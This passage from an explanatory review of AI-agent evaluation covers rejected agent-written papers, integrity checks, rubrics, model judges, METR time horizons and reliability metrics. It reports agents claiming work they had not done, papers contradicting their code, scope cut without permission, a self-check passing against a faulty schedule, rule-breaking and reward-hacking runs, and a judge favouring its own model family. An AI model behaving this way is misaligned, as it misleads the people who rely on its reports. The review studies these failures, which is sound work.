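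The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa found the experimental choices in the personas paper bizarre and thought the agent had made them after the fact. Viet Nguyen objected mainly to a leap in logic in the other paper. The agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow. The papers also exceeded the page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

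Both projects began with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the researchers' early ideas. But the personas agent, which had planned 42 hours of exploration, settled on a method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that the detector could not be built. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures to poor judgement about what is publishable, uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, and an unwillingness to abandon a failing approach. They also found that the agents managed their resources badly and gradually stopped following instructions.

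The agents' own reviewer never accepted either paper, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. In the earlier example, a weak check let bad drafts through, but here the agents submitted drafts that the check had rejected. They responded to criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and gave serious flaws about the same weight as minor ones. One agent declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviewer might have rejected any paper, so these rejections don't show that it could recognise good research.

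Kirgis and colleagues repeated the distribution-shift project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to see whether OpenClaw had caused the first agent's problems. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It found a real data set with a natural shift, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. But its experiments were again too small, and the researchers judged that it made no novel contribution.

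Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance of a weak accept or better. At that rate, both papers would still fail 49% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an agent had written the papers and had their own preferred answers, although such bias is more likely to get a borderline paper rejected than to lower a good one's score to 1 out of 6. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have contributed to the negative result. The team discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Its co-authors also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or became fixed on an early idea.

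### Fifteen research directions with stated conditions

Agents also fail when they know the conditions for success, so missing criteria cannot fully explain their failures. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and specify what a successful follow-up would have to include. The agents received these conditions with the task. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, with no time limit and up to five rounds to review and improve their work.

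None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers.

Requiring a submission to meet every condition is a strict test, because the small chances of failing each one add up, as they do over the steps of a long task. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the criteria specific to each research direction. On four of its 15 papers, it met at least 90% of the criteria that defined scientific success.

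Lee and colleagues used records of 64 attempts to examine what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent was too lenient when checking its own work. In 34 it noted a shortfall but did not fix it, and in 21 it reduced the scope of the project without permission. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four groups of mathematical functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then checked completion against the schedule instead of the original plan, so the check showed all 41 runs as complete even though four planned experiments had never started.

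### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether an agent can work out a goal it hasn't been told. The agent must act in interactive environments, observe what changes and infer the goal from that. People can solve all of the environments, but the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July.

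In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different developers. On the same day, it scored 99.9% in a second harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The 37-point difference shows that the model could do far better with different software around it, so a score from one harness should not be compared with another model's score from the other. The two scores alone do not show which feature helped, or how much other models would gain from software designed for them.

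The choice of harness made much less difference in a test of everyday work. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in up to five harnesses on 100 tasks based on requests to personal assistants, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill. The choice of model explained 95.7% of the variation in pass rates, while the choice of harness explained 0.4%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average pass rate, 62.5%. The harness still mattered for some models, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which passed 64.7% of attempts in one harness and 53.2% in another. The typical run took less than three minutes in every harness, so these agents probably had less history to manage than an agent exploring an unfamiliar environment.

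Even a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 would not show that an agent could handle the finance director's request. Each environment in the benchmark has a preset goal, and software can check whether the agent has reached it, but the director may not yet have decided what she wants.

### Asking experts to compare results

The most direct way to grade open-ended work is to ask experts which of two results they prefer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations. The tasks take an experienced person about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other professionals compared unlabelled work by models and people, spending more than an hour on each comparison. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, matched or beat the human work 47.6% of the time. The 2025 score is a poor guide to current models, but the grading method is still useful.

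Because expert grading is slow and expensive, Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to make the same comparisons. If there are no ties, agreement is the share of comparisons in which two graders prefer the same result, so two graders who chose at random would agree half the time. The automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

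A small difference in agreement can hide a larger difference in accuracy. Suppose one result in every pair really is better, and graders make mistakes independently. Two experts who are each right with probability a agree when they are both right or both wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71

This gives an accuracy of about 82% for each expert. An automated grader that is right with probability g agrees with such an expert when:

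0.82g + 0.18(1 − g) = 0.66

The automated grader would then be right about 75% of the time, so the five-point difference in agreement would mean a seven- or eight-point difference in accuracy. A majority vote of three experts would be right about 92% of the time. Running the automated grader three times would help less if it made the same mistake each time.

These calculations don't apply if the experts disagree because they want different things. One may value a clear layout and another a more detailed analysis, without either being wrong. More votes would then show which result is more popular, but not which one suits a particular client.

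### Rubrics that pass bad work

A rubric lists what a piece of work must contain, which makes the grader's standards explicit, but the people who write it have to anticipate what could go wrong. Lee and colleagues tested how well their rubrics anticipated problems by showing scientists anonymous agent-written follow-ups to the scientists' own papers and recording their criticisms. They then checked whether the rubrics addressed each criticism and, where they did, whether the automated verdict matched the scientist's.

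| Scientist's question | Criticisms | Covered by the rubrics | Matching verdicts, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve its stated goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What major weaknesses would a reviewer raise? | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Does its quality or impact approach the original's? | 73 | 75% | 64% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of all criticisms that the automated grading reproduced. That share is 78% for major weaknesses but only 48% (35 of 73) for scientific quality and impact. The rubrics therefore worked well for checking conditions that scientists had set beforehand, but much less well for judging whether the research was valuable. This comparison starts from scientists' criticisms, so it gives little information about how often the rubrics would fail work that scientists approve of.

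In one case, a scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. Two rubric items covered this, and the automated judge was highly confident that the paper satisfied both, because it compared its method with several earlier ones. But those comparisons didn't explain why the new method took the form it did.

The supplier accounts can show how a rubric goes wrong. Suppose one supplier has sent 60 duplicate invoices for £95 each under a second name, and the firm grades two reports by four criteria, all of which a report must meet:

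| Criterion | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Lists every supplier's balance | Yes | Yes |
| Explains every difference above £100 | Yes | Yes |
| Cites a document for every explanation | Yes | One missing |
| Recommends what to do next | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Report A leaves out invoices below £100, so it misses £5,700 of duplicates. Report B includes them and recommends recovering the money, but omits one citation. The director would much prefer Report B, even though only Report A passes the rubric. The firm could add a criterion about small duplicate invoices, but only once it knows to look for them, and the next bad report may have a different fault.

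Koc and colleagues asked agents to choose a restaurant for a group dinner. The agents chose the right one in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed solely because the agents did not name all the files that supported the choice. This was a real mistake, since the request included naming those files. However, these answers got the same failing grade under the rubric as an answer that chose a closed restaurant would have.

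### How far model judges agree with people

When a model applies the rubric, its judgement is another source of error. Koc and colleagues compared their model judge with human annotators on 278 individual criteria. The two agreed on 250, or 89.9%. Since both passed most of the criteria, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

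The judge passed 198 criteria and failed 80, while the people passed 202 and failed 76. Agreement expected by chance is (198 × 202 + 80 × 76) / 278², or 59.6%, which gives a kappa of 0.75. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

The judge's passes were more reliable than its fails. The annotators agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. On safety criteria, they agreed with 10 of its 17 fails. In a separate check by Koc and colleagues, the judge graded 40 submissions repeatedly and gave six of them both passing and failing overall verdicts.

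A model that grades individual criteria more consistently can still give less consistent overall grades. Lee and colleagues had two models grade the same 52 submissions four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time for 86.5% of the submissions, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, although Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual criteria. When a submission must meet every criterion, one changed answer can reverse the overall result, and Opus 5.5's changes apparently affected decisive criteria more often. A consistent grade can also be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake all four times.

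### Grading the process as well as the paper

A polished paper can report invented results or checks that were never done. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke et al., 2026) therefore grades how an agent worked as well as what it produced. Forty-two physicists turned their own research into its 56 tasks. For each task, the agent receives a brief like one a supervisor might give at the start of a project, with no prescribed method, and must submit numerical results and a scientific paper.

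Software first checks the numerical results. Another agent then reads the paper, code, output files and record of the run, and applies a rubric that includes criteria written by the physicist who set the task. It can check whether the agent really searched the literature or ran the experiments described in the paper. Some criteria are "blockers", which the work must satisfy to pass. The others receive a score s of 0, 1 or 2 and a weight w from 1 to 10. If the numbers are right and the work satisfies every blocker, its final score is:

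score = 100 × Σ(w × s) / (2 × Σw)

A paper that gets 1 on a criterion with weight 8 and 2 on a criterion with weight 2 scores 60 if it passes every blocker. If it fails one, it scores zero, however good the writing is.

Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest performer, got correct numerical results in 77 of its 168 attempts (45.8%) but passed the full evaluation in only 46 (27.4%). The other 31 numerically correct attempts would have counted as successes if the software check had been the whole test.

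The physicists also examined why GPT-6 Astra's attempts had failed. Insufficiently rigorous reasoning contributed to 48% of the failures, poor physical intuition to 34% and problems with the literature to 27%. In a typical reasoning error, the agent checked its answer using the same wrong assumption that had produced it. Claude Fable 5's completion check had a similar flaw because it relied on the faulty schedule it was supposed to verify.

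This review also found mistakes in the grading. Nine of GPT-6 Astra's 168 attempts had been marked as failures when they should have passed, and correcting them raised its pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. You et al. then fixed the defects they had found in the tasks and reran or regraded the affected attempts. They also applied the relevant parts of the rubrics to papers and manuscripts the physicists had written, which scored 96.2% on average. This suggests that good human work can meet the standard. As the reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient towards models from its own family, so developers should be careful about using a model to judge others in its family.

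### Vague requests and rising scores

Some failures blamed on agents come from requests that leave out too much. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by shortening their prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find the relevant data, how to approach the task and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A professional might also do worse with a short brief and no chance to ask questions, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the model is less capable than a person.

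You et al. also found it hard to decide who was at fault. Problems with following instructions contributed to 26% of GPT-6 Astra's failures, and in many of these cases the physicists believed a human expert would have understood what they meant. It is reasonable to expect an agent to know a field's conventions, but not a preference the user has never expressed.

Vagueness does not explain all the failures. In tests by Kirgis and colleagues, agents broke explicit rules about page limits and exploration time. In tests by Lee and colleagues, agents had a full list of conditions but sometimes claimed to have completed work they had not done.

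Newer models are improving quickly, which is a stronger reason for caution about these failures. In You and colleagues' physics tasks, Claude Opus 5 passed 9.5% of attempts, and Opus 5.5, released about two months later, passed 27.4%. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7.1%, GPT-6 Sol 14.3% and GPT-6.1 Sol 19.6%. Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind both rejected NeurIPS-style papers, passed none of Lee and colleagues' integrity checks, while Opus 5.5 passed four of 15. The two rejections are therefore weak evidence about what the best models of late 2026 can do.

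These gains come from tasks with a written rubric or test. Once such criteria exist, developers can train models on similar ones, and the models may get better at meeting stated criteria without getting better at choosing their own. Nobody can tell from these scores alone how much of the improvement would carry over to the supplier accounts.

The firm could find out by giving its agent the same accounts with three briefs. One would contain only the director's original request, another would spell out all her conditions, and the last would repeat the short request but let the agent ask her questions. If the agent did well only with the full brief, it probably couldn't work out what to ask. If it did badly even with the full brief, the vagueness of the original request would not be the main problem.

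## Measuring time horizons and reliability

A firm that scores an agent's work on many tasks needs a way to summarise the scores. The best-known summary is METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A later version of the paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes.

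### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR measures the length of its tasks by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

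Agents then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, or about 1,000 runs for each model. The tasks have clear success criteria that software can check. Language models and people also check the runs for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work.

The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which is equivalent to:

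S(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^b]

S(t) is the predicted success rate on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. It gives 80% when (t/h)^b is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b).

METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, imply that b is about 1. The curve then predicts:

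| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 59 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 6% |

The same curve would put the 99% horizon at 36 seconds. METR doesn't report that figure because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so they usually work for much less than 16 hours. METR counts processing 400 unrelated invoices as one short task repeated 400 times. It would be a long task only if the work on later invoices depended on earlier ones.

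### The latest values

METR estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, both released in 2026. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The suite has few tasks longer than 16 hours, so estimates above that length depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose the longest available tasks take eight hours and a model solves 90% of them. Its 50% horizon is 72 hours if b, the steepness of the curve, is 1, and 24 hours if b is 2.

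METR updated its measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on work relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The last two sources are second-hand accounts, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction of the trend.

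Progress was weaker on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations for METR, but its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How much cheating counts

Scoring decisions can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

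A small example shows how the same runs can give such different answers. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 12-hour tasks, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three cheating runs. With b equal to 1, the three ways of counting give:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 8 hours |
| Leave them out | 57% | 16 hours |
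| Count them as successes | 70% | 28 hours |

A model that cheats when asked to reconcile a firm's accounts has failed at the task the firm wanted done. But it might have been able to do the work honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. A firm comparing two models' time horizons should check that both figures treat cheating the same way.

### Errors in the human times

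Estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, treating each task's length as uncertain. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a person who gives up after ten hours doesn't affect the average. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

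The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't affect how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time. The choice of tasks seems to matter less. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on a larger suite, most of the new values fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

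A tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better.

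### Tidy tasks and real work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, so that people and agents can attempt them without other context. Real work usually depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. METR reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with automatic tests.

OpenAI's data on its own research staff allow a rough comparison. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own. Fitting METR's type of curve to these shares, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives the last two rows:

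| | March 2026 | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon is far below the working week reported for METR's tasks. It more than doubled while the 80% horizon hardly changed. METR, however, finds similar trends at both levels. The 80% values are especially rough because they rely on extrapolating from two points to tasks much shorter than any in the data.

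In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons measured on benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. But OpenAI warns that staff may give better models different tasks, so agents could improve without their success rate rising. Agents' success rates in OpenAI's data also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to serve models, so the average depends on the mix of work.

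### Why a horizon can't show brittleness

A time horizon is a single number that combines results from many tasks and runs, all done under one set of conditions. Suppose two agents each complete half of a set of four-hour accounting tasks and have the same time horizon. The firm's software then starts writing dates in another format, and the first agent still completes half the tasks while the second completes a tenth. More testing with the old date format would not have revealed this difference.

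An average success rate does not show whether failures are predictable. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, which was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that succeeded on a random half of its attempts at every task would have had the same average.

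### Success at least once and success every time

Repeated attempts can separate these two kinds of agent. If an agent has probability p of completing a task and its runs are independent, then for that task:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that they all do. Both are then averaged over tasks. The table compares an agent that has an 80% chance on every task with one that always completes the same 80% of tasks and never completes the others:

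| | 80% chance on every task | Always completes 80% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 80% |

Which agent is better depends on whether the firm can recognise a correct reconciliation. If it can, it could run the first agent up to five times on each account and get a correct reconciliation for almost all of them. If it can't, the second agent is easier to manage, because staff can learn which accounts it gets wrong and handle those themselves.

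Real agents usually fall between these extremes. In τ-bench, a customer service simulation, GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on one attempt. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) notes that its success rate was 25% when all eight attempts at a task had to succeed. If every task had been equally hard and every run independent, that rate would have been 2%, so GPT-4o must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

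A pass^k score alone does not determine the success rate on a single attempt. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 62.5% of the questions in a financial and data analysis test on all five attempts. Its average success rate on one attempt could be from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 91%, if every question had the same chance of success.

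If an agent succeeds on four of six runs, squaring 4/6 gives an estimate of 44% for pass^2. Squaring overestimates pass^2 on average because it also pairs each run with itself. A better method is to count only pairs of different runs. Six of the 15 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate is 40%.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Even pass^k uses identical instructions and conditions for every attempt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore add changes of wording, faults and other measures. They took four broad concerns from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can be catastrophic, and turned them into 12 metrics:

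| Concern | What the metrics compare or count |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and resources used across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, changes in the environment, and rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how severe the violations are |

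Outcome consistency is:

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and p̂ is the agent's observed success rate on each. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. With very many runs, the agent that has an 80% chance of success on every task would score 0.36, while the agent that always completes the same 80% of tasks would score 1. An agent that fails everything also scores 1, so the metric means little without accuracy.

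With few runs, the formula makes agents look more consistent than they are. Over five runs, the agent that succeeds 80% of the time would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and one that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.20 instead of 0.

All three robustness metrics are ratios of accuracy under changed conditions to accuracy under the original ones:

R = min(accuracy after the change / original accuracy, 1)

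If rewording the tasks lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 72%, the ratio R is 72/80, or 0.90. R can miss new failures when new successes offset them. If the model fails ten tasks it had passed before the rewording and passes ten it had failed, R is still 1.

Calibration compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. The researchers asked each agent, after it had finished a task, to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They then sorted the tasks into groups by confidence and calculated:

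P_cal = 1 − Σ (n/N) |accuracy − average confidence|

In this formula, n is the number of tasks in a group and N is the total. Suppose an agent is 90% confident on 60 tasks but gets 75% right, and is 60% confident on 40 tasks and gets 60% right. The weighted error is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09, so its calibration is 0.91.

A well-calibrated agent may still be unable to tell which tasks it has failed. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, by pairing successes with failures and counting how often the agent gave the success higher confidence.

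### Two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, the test for general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out another 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

Each model attempted each task five times under normal conditions. For the robustness tests, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of every instruction, with the abbreviations, typos and fragments that real users produce. Software injected faults such as timeouts into tool calls with a probability of 20%. Other runs renamed data fields and changed the format of dates and times, so that "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".

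Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in different orders, and outcome consistency remained low for every model. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

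Most models scored near the maximum for robustness to tool faults and environment changes, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. Rewording had a larger effect on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a question may start a completely different search. Calibration improved noticeably in newer models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, although most models' confidence was still almost useless for identifying failures, and it got worse on GAIA for some of the newest models.

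The scores for tool faults are high partly because the test software resolves most faults before they reach the agent. In the published procedure, the software automatically retries a failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 10.5% of the injected faults remain after all three retries, so about 2% of tool calls reach the agent as faults. An agent making 20 calls would have about a 35% chance of encountering at least one fault, whereas without automatic retries it would almost certainly encounter one.

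Averaging the metrics also makes progress look smaller. Overall reliability is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness is the average of three ratios. Two of those ratios are already near 1, so raising the third from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only about 0.01 to overall reliability. The slow improvement in outcome consistency is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the slow rise in overall reliability.

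Some of the sensitivity to rewording may also come from bad paraphrases. The researchers told GPT-4o to preserve all the information, but the filter they describe removed only stray formatting and very short paraphrases. A paraphrase that dropped a detail could have made even a robust agent fail.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover few of the tasks agents face, and that a different harness might change the results. They used a language model to judge safety violations and did not test deliberate attacks. They also set the randomness of the models' output to zero where they could, which may have made agents look more consistent than in ordinary use. They used only 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, so small differences between models on that benchmark are weak evidence that one is better.

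### Whether better models make reliability redundant

Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its users can learn to avoid, while the other fails unpredictably. One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway, since an agent that completes every task is perfectly consistent and can justifiably be 100% confident. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but reply that current models are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep creating harder ones.

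For consistency, the objection gains force well before accuracy reaches 100%. High average accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be over many independent runs:

| Average accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Lowest possible pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 | 33% |
| 95% | 0.81 | 77% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 95% |

A high success rate on familiar tasks limits how inconsistent an agent can be on them, but not how much its performance can drop when conditions change. An agent could complete every task in the original wording and fail all of them when the wording changes. As models improve, measuring consistency on familiar tasks will become less useful, but testing under changed conditions will still be necessary.

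More reliability is not always better. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a brainstorming tool should not produce the same ideas every time, so developers can weight the metrics differently or leave some out.

### How reliability changes with task length

To study the effect of task length, Khanal and colleagues wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally among four lengths, from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours of estimated human time. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs. In the basic harness, the average success rate on one attempt fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest.

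The researchers also gave partial credit. Each task has several parts with weights that add up to 1, and an agent earns the weight of every part it completes correctly. In one database repair, for example, finding the cause is worth 0.25, fixing it 0.35, preserving the data 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. Average partial credit changed very differently across the three kinds of work:

| Work | Under 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
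|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

This is partly because human time is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Reading takes people a long time but may take an agent one step. Time horizons are also measured in human time, so a horizon measured on software tasks may not carry over to the supplier accounts.

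Results on short tasks were also a poor guide to which model would do best on long ones. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of the shortest tasks and 34% of the longest, while Llama 3.3 70B completed 75% and 55%. The study limited each attempt to 120,000 input tokens, which may have cut off some long attempts, and it included no proprietary models.

Khanal and colleagues call the relationship between task length and pass^k the reliability decay curve. But most of the results they report for it are averages for single attempts, so they show falling success more clearly than falling repeatability.

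The study also concludes that success falls faster than predicted by p^t, the formula for independent steps. Its comparison treats tasks of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long as the shortest ones, so a model with a success rate of p on the shortest tasks should have a rate of p^4 on the 30-to-120-minute tasks. Eight of the ten models did better than this, and only GLM-4.5 Air and Qwen3 30B did worse. The study therefore doesn't establish that success falls faster than the formula predicts.

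Another of their metrics, the variance amplification factor, divides the variance of success on the two longer groups of tasks by the variance on the two shorter ones. The strongest models had the highest values, which Khanal and colleagues interpret as a sign of capability. But the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with success rate p is p(1 − p), and this alone reproduces most of the pattern:

| Model | Success, shorter tasks | Success, longer tasks | Reported factor | Factor from p(1 − p) |
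|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.60 | 2.44 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.37 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The factor therefore adds little information beyond the two success rates. A model whose success rate falls from 94% to 83% gets a high value because its results on short tasks hardly varied.

### Detecting a meltdown

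An agent sometimes stops making progress and begins to repeat actions, contradict itself or invent the output of its tools. Khanal and colleagues call this a meltdown and try to detect it from the mix of tools in the agent's last five calls. They calculate the entropy of that mix, the same quantity that measures uncertainty in text, but in bits instead of nats. They count a meltdown as starting when the entropy exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier.

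| Tools in the last five calls | Entropy in bits | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One tool five times | 0 | No |
| Two tools, used three times and twice | 0.97 | No |
| Three tools, used twice, twice and once | 1.52 | No |
| Four tools, one of them used twice | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 | Yes |

The detector therefore responds to variety in an agent's actions. It gives a score of zero to an agent that endlessly repeats the same failed search, although looping is one of the behaviours the measure is meant to catch. It can also flag an agent for sensible work, such as listing a folder, reading a file, searching the web, writing a summary and reading another file.

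This casts doubt on the study's finding that some of the best models melt down most often. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the highest partial credit on the longest tasks (0.87 and 0.89), and the detector flagged 19% and 13% of their attempts. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control. A simpler possibility is that these models use a wider range of tools. To decide between these explanations, people would have to read a sample of flagged and unflagged attempts without knowing which were which.

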